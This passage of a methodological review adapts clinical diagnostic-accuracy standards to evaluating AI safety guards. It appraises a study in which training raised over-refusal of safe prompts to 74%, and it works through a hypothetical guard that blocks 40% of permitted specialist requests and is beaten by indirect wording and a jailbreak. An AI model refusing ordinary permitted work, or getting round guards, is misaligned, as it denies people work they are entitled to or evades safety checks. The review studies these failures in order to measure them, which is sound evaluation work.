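Phase 5 has four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. In each domain, signaling questions help reviewers judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that the study's methods distorted the estimate. For the first three domains, reviewers also judge applicability, which is how well the study matches the review's question. An unbiased study can still be inapplicable, for instance if it measured a guard's accuracy in a language that the operator's users don't speak.

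Reviewers using QUADAS-2 gave each study one set of ratings. The change to rating individual estimates matters for defenses because a single paper often reports an attack success rate, an over-refusal rate and a comparison with another defense, each measured on different prompts and sometimes scored by different judges.

### A worked appraisal

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. The model generated its own refusals for training, and they used the guard model WildGuard to check that these were refusals. Their evaluation has a common design, with harmful benchmarks, a separate harmless set and automated judges. It is better than many because it reports over-refusal prominently.

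The appraisal covers three estimates:

- One version of the model gave unsafe answers to 0.14% of prompts on average across three harmful benchmarks, down from 26.26% before training. The guard model LlamaGuard-3 was the judge.
- The same version refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. WildGuard was the judge.
- Another version, trained with additional harmless prompts, refused 87.72% of the forbidden requests and 4.16% of the permitted ones in a set of 1,539 political pairs. WildGuard was again the judge.

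Suppose the review asks how well such a model separates forbidden from permitted political requests in a public-sector assistant. The ideal trial would run one fixed version of the model on a random sample of the political requests that reach the assistant. Trained people would label every sampled request under the written policy without seeing the model's response, and the analysis would include all of these requests.

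The ratings below are this reference's own, made using QUADAS-3. Each cell gives the risk of bias, then the concern about applicability. QUADAS-3 does not assess applicability for the analysis domain.

| Domain | Unsafe answers (0.14%) | XSTest over-refusal (74%) | Political pairs (88% and 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | High / high | High / high | Unclear / unclear |
| Index test | High / unclear | Unclear / unclear | Unclear / unclear |
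| Target condition | Unclear / high | Low / high | High / low |
| Analysis | Low | Unclear | Unclear |
| Overall | High / high | High / high | High / unclear |

**Participants.** The harmful and harmless prompts come from unrelated sources, a two-gate design that can inflate accuracy. Neither source is about political persuasion. Because XSTest's safe prompts look dangerous, the 74% refusal rate almost certainly overstates how often the model would refuse ordinary users. The over-refusal measure leaves out XSTest's contrasting unsafe prompts.

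The political pairs are a better design because both requests in a pair share a topic, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything on that topic. But in both published examples the forbidden request is a command and the permitted one is a question, so a model might have learned to refuse commands. López-Ávila and colleagues also had not finished checking for near-duplicates between the training and test prompts.

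**Index test.** The 0.14% belongs to the strongest of many versions, which was chosen using the same results, so it is probably somewhat too favorable. The other two estimates use WildGuard to identify refusals, but WildGuard also screened the refusals used in training, so the model may have learned phrasing that WildGuard detects easily. Every test used a single message and no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), whereas a deployed assistant would normally have one.

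**Target condition.** XSTest's labels are reliable but don't reflect a policy on persuasion. LlamaGuard-3 fits such a policy even less well. Its elections category covers only false statements about electoral systems, so it could classify targeted propaganda as safe.

The labels on the pairs follow the policy, but they come from the program that generated the prompts. That program aimed to make 40% of the forbidden requests borderline. One request labeled harmful is for an argument that the Australian Border Force enforced a refugee policy maliciously, which many people would call ordinary political opinion. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests as a choice each deployment must make, not an objective fact.

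**Analysis.** All 2,915 harmful prompts received a safety score. For the estimates that rely on WildGuard, the software counted any unreadable verdict as an answer and did not record how many there were. The effect is probably tiny, because only one of 40,293 verdicts was unreadable when the team built its training data. Because more than 100 files of refusal scores are missing for each harmful benchmark, the main comparisons use unsafe answers and report an attack success rate instead of a sensitivity.

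The study reports no confidence intervals. This is a gap in reporting but not a source of bias, and readers can calculate the intervals from the denominators in the study. For example, a rate of 74% (185 of 250 prompts) has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 79%.

All three estimates have a high overall risk of bias, but for different reasons. Human labels would most improve the estimate for the political pairs, and a sample of real requests would most improve the XSTest figure. These flaws mainly make the exact values unreliable, and none of them could plausibly explain a rise in refusals from 2% to 74%.

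Smaller differences are more vulnerable to judge bias and random variation. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced the harmless training answers with ones that Qwen3-8B had written and WildGuard had approved, and over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. WildGuard had not checked the old answers, so part of the gain could come from training the model to give answers that WildGuard, the judge, approves. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds also differed by up to 8 points on this measure. A second recipe showed a larger drop, from 25.2% to 4.4%, which makes the improvement more believable.

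Nearly every criticism in this appraisal relies on information the team disclosed. If the team had used the same design but disclosed less, the paper would have been harder to criticize but no more reliable.

### Whether reporting standards work

Reporting has improved slowly since 2003. *Reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Korevaar and Cohen, 2015) combined six comparisons of studies published before and after STARD and found that the later studies reported an average of 1.4 more of its 25 items. In twelve leading journals, the average rose from 11.9 items in 2000 to 13.6 in 2004 and 15.3 in 2012, although all but one of those journals endorsed STARD by 2012. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of the rise STARD caused.

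In *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies*, adherence rose from 62% to 79% for heart CT scans after STARD was introduced, but stayed at about 72% for SPECT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer. Good reporting was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with whether its instructions to authors mentioned STARD.

Two radiology journals allow a rough comparison between requiring STARD and recommending it. *Radiology* made the checklist mandatory in 2016 (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023, *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*). *European Radiology* began encouraging its use in 2017, and *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) examined the effect. The table shows the share of articles that reported each item adequately.

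| Item | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 (mandatory) | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 (encouraged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Sampling method | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Index test threshold | 59% | 70% | 45% | 49% |
| Blinding of reference assessors | 26% | 37% | 21% | 26% |
| Indeterminate results | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Missing data | 31% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
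| Sample size | 5% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Cross-tabulation | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |

Articles in *Radiology* reported 2.2 more of the 29 items in 2019 than in 2015 (95% interval 1.2 to 3.3), while articles in *European Radiology* reported 1.2 more. If the two journals would otherwise have changed at the same rate, *Radiology*'s requirement added about one item more than *European Radiology*'s encouragement did. This estimate is rough because *Radiology* started from a higher level and the analysis covered only 66 of its articles.

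The results for individual items are more informative than the total. Flow diagrams became nearly universal in *Radiology*, while the handling of indeterminate and missing results did not improve. Timing may explain some of the differences between items, since authors can draw a diagram after a study ends but have to plan the sample size before it starts. It doesn't explain why only 3 of 27 articles in 2019 included the cross-tabulation, which takes minutes to produce from finished data. Journals that require a checklist evidently also have to check the answers authors give on it.

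Studies of AI tests had similar gaps before STARD-AI existed. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) assessed 51 abstracts from two 2019 conferences against an 11-item version of STARD for abstracts. The average abstract covered 5.8 items. Only eight gave an estimate of accuracy with its uncertainty, and only 28 gave the numbers of participants with and without the condition. The abstracts used 30 performance measures between them. Thirty abstracts reported overall accuracy, ten reported sensitivity and 11 reported specificity. Neither conference had asked authors to follow the checklist, so these results show that a standard was needed but don't measure whether having one improves reporting.

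All of this evidence is about reporting, and better reporting does not necessarily mean better studies. In *Radiology*, the share of studies that planned their data collection in advance fell from 59% to 41% while reporting scores rose. With so few articles, the fall could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement. Case-control studies, the design most prone to inflated accuracy, had the same median score as cohort studies, 18.5 items out of 29. A high STARD score is therefore little reason to believe an accuracy figure, although fuller reporting makes the figure much easier to check.

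QUADAS-3 is too new to have similar evidence. In *Piloting QUADAS-3*, Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues tried it with 16 workshop participants, seven researchers who thought aloud while using it, and seven authors of real reviews. Most of them liked it, and their comments led to clearer wording. Users' opinions can't show whether independent reviewers would give the same estimate the same rating.

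## A reporting standard for refusal-based defenses

A study of a refusal-based defense could follow STARD-AI closely and still leave out how much ordinary work the defense disrupts, because STARD-AI is a guideline for tests on patients. AI researchers and government institutes have written more relevant guidance, which covers model versions, judges and red-teaming well but includes little about harmless requests.

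### Existing checklists and guidance

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. A developer's report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Many of the criteria would suit a study of refusals, including those on the number of test items, agreement between graders, the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. But STREAM is for capability benchmarks rather than tests of safeguards. None of its criteria requires results on harmless requests, although McCaslin and colleagues mention that testing a model with its safeguards on can show how they affect usability.

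In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models and then proposed the 13-item VERSIO-AI checklist. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Three core items cover the model version, the capability level the paper makes claims about, and the reasoning mode, and together they take about two sentences to report. The checklist is meant to let readers reconstruct how a model was set up and judge how far the conclusions extend, but a study could meet both aims without testing any harmless requests.

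The ten items from the CASCADE audit come closest to a standard for refusals. They cover the outcome counts, the referral rate, the precision of denials, the overlap between test and reference data, and a baseline that uses only traces of how the test set was built. None of them specifies which harmless requests to test or requires evidence from benign tasks.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also reviewed six published defenses for the Model Context Protocol and found that only three reported a usable false positive rate. One of the three, by Jamshidi and colleagues, had a false positive rate of 21.6% with all its protections on, and task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4%. An earlier version of the Jamshidi paper listed false positive rates of 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0%, which were actually the shares of harmless requests that the defense let through. Readers could have spotted the mistake immediately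 if the table had included the counts.

Two studies make narrower recommendations. Afrasyab, whose checklist draws partly on STARD-AI, concludes that safety effects scored by a judge should be evaluated together with helpfulness. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), which introduces a set of Kazakh test prompts, recommends reporting refusal rates by category, the method used to recognize refusals, and any safety settings. These recommendations don't include a refusal rate on harmless prompts.

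Official guidance on safeguards concentrates on whether they resist misuse. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends that developers follow five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

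The evidence can come from red-teaming, existing datasets or automated attacks, and the institute recommends that third parties gather or assess it. The institute's summary of the five steps doesn't mention harmless requests, so a system that refused everything could apparently pass them all.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends recording the expertise, time and access of the people who attack a safeguard. It also advises developers to consider the benefits and drawbacks of safeguards. It lists cost, transparency, researcher access and user privacy as trade-offs, but not the refusal of legitimate requests.

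No standards body, journal or regulator appears to have adopted an equivalent of STARD for refusals as of December 2026. The nearest international document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explicitly excludes safeguard testing, including automated refusal testing. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for evaluating AI, may cover it later. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft in January 2026, covers the reporting of automated benchmarks. NIST expects to produce voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a wider gap, with virtually no established standards of best practice for evaluating advanced AI.

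### An adapted checklist

The checklist below combines items from these sources with three proposed additions. The last column gives each item's origin, and asterisks mark the five that would be mandatory.

| Item | Clinical item | What to report for a defense | Error it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended use | What the defense should stop, who uses the system, and what happens after a flag | Judging a screening step as if it refused requests by itself | STARD-AI |
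| 2 | Reference standard and blinding | The policy, the unit labeled, who or what assigned the labels, what they could see, and how often they agreed | Blaming or crediting the defense for a judge's errors | STARD-AI, STREAM |
| 3 | Index test version and threshold | Versions of the model and guard, active layers, system prompt, threshold, and how the developer chose it | Combining figures from different systems | STARD-AI, VERSIO-AI |
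| 4 | Eligibility and sampling | Where the requests came from, when, how the evaluator chose them, and results by stratum | Spectrum bias | STARD-AI, CASCADE audit |
| 5 | Training and test data | Duplicates, shared templates and overlap with training data, with results recalculated without them | Mistaking memorized prompts for detection | STARD-AI, CASCADE audit |
| 6* | Indeterminate results | Separate counts of refusals, partial answers, fallbacks, referrals and errors, and how each one is scored | Choosing the most flattering way to count | STARD-AI, CASCADE audit |
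| 7 | Participant flow | Requests collected, excluded and lost, with reasons | Dropping failures before the analysis | STARD-AI |
| 8* | Cross-tabulation | Counts of harmful and harmless requests that the defense stopped and let through | Hiding one kind of error in a combined score | STARD-AI |
| 9 | Statistical uncertainty | Confidence intervals that allow for near-identical requests | Treating chance differences as real | STARD, STREAM |
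| 10* | Results in people without the disease | Over-refusal on ordinary and boundary requests, at the same operating point as the safety result | Rewarding a system for refusing everything | Proposed |
| 11* | Adverse events | Performance on permitted tasks, with and without the defense | Missing damage that a count of refusals doesn't show | Proposed |
| 12* | Prevalence in the intended setting | A range of plausible prevalences, with the positive predictive value at each end | Applying the precision of a balanced test to real traffic | Proposed |
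| 13 | None | What adaptive attackers found, with their skills, access and budget | Treating a fixed test as proof against determined attackers | AISI, NIST |
| 14 | Access to data and code | The outcome for each request, or an independent party's confirmation of the counts | Making claims that nobody can check | STARD-AI, STREAM |

A study that left out a mandatory item could not claim to follow the standard. For the other nine items, authors could write "not done" and give a reason. Items 6 and 8 come from published checklists, but making them mandatory is part of the proposal.

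The proposed items build on existing work. STARD already requires results for people without the disease, and proposed Item 10 extends this by splitting the harmless cases into ordinary and boundary requests. Ho and colleagues suggest calculating precision at several prevalences, and proposed Item 12 requires it.

Some guard-model papers already meet part of item 10. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and concludes that the guard does not tend to over-refuse. If that figure covers all 250 safe prompts, it represents 12 mistakes, with a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 8.2%. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower rate for Arbiter's successor on the same benchmark. Item 10 would also require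 the share of ordinary requests wrongly flagged.

Evaluators need to compare a defended system with the undefended one on refusals as well as on tasks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whichever component was responsible. On 100 harmless prompts, the false refusal rate was 8% without any defense, 26% with a guard model, and 39% with an added prompt that primes the model to refuse. The guard therefore added 18 points and the priming prompt added 31. The priming prompt blocks nothing itself, so an evaluator who counted only blocked requests would have attributed no false refusals to it. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, the false refusal rate with the same priming prompt was 86%.

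### A defense that "blocks 98% of attacks"

Suppose a paper presents Gatehouse, an invented guard model for a general assistant. The abstract includes the claim "98% of attacks blocked", and a later section gives a false positive rate of 0.5%. Most readers would conclude that Gatehouse stops nearly all misuse and almost never interferes with legitimate use.

Item 6 requires the outcomes behind the 98%. All the numbers are hypothetical.

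| Outcome | Harmful requests | Ordinary harmless requests | Boundary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 820 | 150 | 110 |
| Sent to a weaker model | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Answered in part | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Answered in full | 20 | 9,700 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

The next table gives the rest of the completed checklist.

| Item | Entry for Gatehouse |
|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | Reduce misuse of a general assistant; a flag leads to a refusal, a fallback or a partial answer |
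| 2. Labels | Two experts applied a written policy without seeing the system's responses (kappa 0.72), then checked the responses to harmful requests for harmful help |
| 3. Version and threshold | Same version throughout, but a threshold of 0.3 for the 98% and 0.5 for the false positive rate of 0.5% |
| 4. Sampling | Harmful requests from public benchmarks, 900 worded openly and 100 indirectly; ordinary requests from a random week of traffic; boundary requests from working chemists and security testers |
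| 5. Overlap | 150 harmful requests closely match training prompts |
| 7. Flow | 30 possibly harmful requests excluded because the experts disagreed |
| 8. Cross-tabulation | Intervened in 980 of 1,000 harmful, 300 of 10,000 ordinary and 200 of 500 boundary requests |
| 9. Uncertainty | Attack success 6.0% (95% interval 4.7% to 7.6%); interventions in boundary requests 40% (36% to 44%) |
| 10. Over-refusal at a threshold of 0.3 | Ordinary requests 3%, against 0.4% without Gatehouse; boundary requests 40%, against 8% |
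| 11. Permitted tasks | 300 of 400 completed, against 320 without Gatehouse |
| 12. Prevalence | 0.01% to 1%, giving a positive predictive value of 0.3% to 25% |
| 13. Adaptive attack | Two experts had 40 hours each, and one found a reusable jailbreak after 11 hours |
| 14. Checking | An outside institute confirmed the counts; the requests remain private |

"Blocked" here means anything short of a full answer. Gatehouse refused only 82% of the harmful requests. The experts found harmful help in all 20 full answers, 25 of the partial answers and 15 of the weaker model's answers, so the attack success rate was 60 / 1,000, or 6%. Without Gatehouse, the rate was 25%, because the assistant already refused or failed at most harmful requests. Gatehouse therefore prevented harmful help in 190 of the 1,000 cases, not in all 980 counted as blocked.

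The failures were also concentrated in indirect requests. The model gave harmful help on 40 of the 100 indirect requests, but on only 20 of the 900 openly worded ones (2.2%). If half of real misuse is indirect, the attack success rate would be about 21%. The 150 prompts that closely match training data also lowered the overall rate. All 60 failures were among the other 850 requests, a rate of 7.1%. The 30 excluded requests matter less, because even if all of them were harmful and had drawn harmful help, the rate would have been 8.7% (90 / 1,030).

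The two headline numbers for Gatehouse, intervention in 98% of harmful requests and a false positive rate of 0.5%, come from different thresholds, and no threshold in the study gave both. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate was 0.5%, but Gatehouse intervened in only 85% of harmful requests. At 0.3, it intervened in 98% of harmful requests, but also in 3% of ordinary requests and 40% of boundary requests.

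If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a million requests would lead to 980 interventions in harmful requests and 29,970 in harmless ones, so about 3% of interventions would be correct. For deciding whether to install Gatehouse, it is more useful to compare it with the undefended assistant. Gatehouse would add about 26,000 interventions in harmless requests and prevent 190 harmful answers, or about 137 additional interventions for each harmful answer prevented. Some of those interventions only send the user to a weaker model, which disrupts the user less than a refusal.

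The assistant also completed 20 fewer tasks with Gatehouse than the 320 it could complete without it. If it lost 24 tasks and, through chance differences between runs, gained 4, the 95% interval for the drop of 5 percentage points would be about 2.5 to 7.5 points, so the loss is probably real.

A fair abstract would report that Gatehouse cut attack success on public benchmarks from 25% to 6%, but that 40% of indirect requests still obtained harmful help. It would also report that, at the same threshold, Gatehouse interfered with 3% of ordinary requests and 40% of permitted specialist requests. A general assistant might benefit from this defense, but a chemistry laboratory would probably reject it, and nobody should rely on it alone against a skilled attacker.

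### Objections to a standard

Developers may worry that disclosure helps attackers, and some checklist items do carry this risk. For example, an attacker who sees the 40% figure for indirect requests learns what kind of wording to try, and examples of successful attacks would reveal even more. But most of the mandatory items reveal little about how to defeat a defense, especially those on harmless requests and permitted tasks.

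Developers can give sensitive details to an independent party. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of public reports, give them to a body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. NIST likewise recommends sharing as much about safeguards as possible without making them ineffective. For Gatehouse, the developer could publish the overall counts and let the outside institute confirm the results for each wording. Readers would have to trust the institute, which is a loss but much better than having no check.

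Laboratories also can't publish their users' conversations, but the standard doesn't require them to. They can report counts, such as 300 interventions in 10,000 requests, which identify nobody. Anthropic has already published the increase in refusals on 5,000 of its own conversations. Labeling the sample is harder, since someone has to decide which requests were harmless, and privacy rules may limit who can read them. A company could ask users for permission, but people who agree may differ from those who don't. Academic researchers without access to traffic could use a public collection such as WildChat and state that it may not match any particular service.

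Another concern is that developers will train on any benchmark the standard names. They already train on OR-Bench, and a guard could learn to pass XSTest without getting better at recognizing harmless requests. The checklist therefore specifies kinds of requests instead of naming a benchmark. NAAIMES notes that keeping test questions or answers private reduces contamination. But results from different private sets are hard to compare, so ideally an outside body would run several defenses on the same hidden set. Ordinary traffic is less vulnerable to training on the test, because a developer who reduces false refusals on new random samples of it, without losing sensitivity, has improved the service for real users.

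Few articles in *Radiology* included the cross-tabulation even after the journal made STARD mandatory, which gives good reason to expect superficial compliance with a standard for refusal-based defenses too. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, they would ask about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions, rather than whether a report describes how the test was developed. They also had five people score two model reports with a draft of STREAM and clarified the wording afterward.

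Most of the mandatory items for refusals are numbers, which are harder to fake with a vague sentence. A submission system could reject an empty cell or check that the counts add up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research finding that journals that require data sharing publish more reproducible results. Reviewers would still need an appraisal tool such as QUADAS-3 to judge whether the team chose suitable requests.

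Following the standard would also take work. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş designed their ten items so that none needs an additional experiment, but items 10 and 11 of this standard often would. The computing cost is modest, but expert labels for boundary requests are expensive, and a small academic team might be able to get only 100. It could still comply by reporting the wide confidence interval that comes with a small sample.

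The strongest objection is that severe risks can justify many false refusals, as Anthropic argued when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. NIST's draft likewise recommends a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain. Requiring developers to report over-refusal rates might push them toward weaker safeguards, because journalists and customers notice refusals more readily than prevented disasters.

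However, the standard sets no maximum over-refusal rate. A developer could block every biology request and still comply, as long as it reported doing so. If one request in a million were harmful, Gatehouse would add about 137,000 interventions in harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented. That could be acceptable for stopping help with a pandemic pathogen, but it would be absurd for stopping insults. Without the over-refusal rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the harm prevented justifies the interventions in harmless requests, or whether a better classifier could provide the same protection with fewer of them.

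The standard should allow an exception for urgent cases. A developer who discovers a dangerous capability shouldn't have to wait for experts to label boundary requests before deploying a defense. The developer could deploy it immediately, state that the over-refusal results are missing, and publish them by a fixed date.

### Who could require it

Journals and conferences could act first, because they already control what authors must submit. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 that McCaslin and colleagues call perhaps the most successful reporting standard in the field. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject, before review, any paper without VERSIO-AI's three core items. A journal could do the same with the five mandatory items for refusals, though editors would have to check the entries as well as collect the form. Funders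 could pay for the model access and expert labels that the tests need, and make disclosure a condition of the grant.

Journals have little influence over system cards, where companies publish many of their claims about deployed defenses. Laboratories could adopt the standard voluntarily, and only they can measure over-refusal on their own traffic. A laboratory that did so alone might look worse than competitors who reported only blocked attacks. A joint commitment would reduce that disadvantage. Large customers could also ask for the completed checklist before buying a model, since refusals disrupt their work.

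Regulators and government institutes could make the results comparable. The UK AI Security Institute could add harmless requests to the safeguards assessment template that accompanies its principles, and NIST could cover them in one of its planned guidelines. Following either document would be voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring, according to NAAIMES, that model evaluations demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A regulator could reasonably treat an attack success rate reported without the over-refusal rate at the same setting as weak evidence of external validity, because it doesn't show that the system would remain usable.

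A legal requirement should probably start with disclosure to an independent examiner and publication of the five mandatory items. Fixed limits on over-refusal would be premature because the acceptable rate depends on the harm and the users, and few developers have yet published the figures needed to set a limit.
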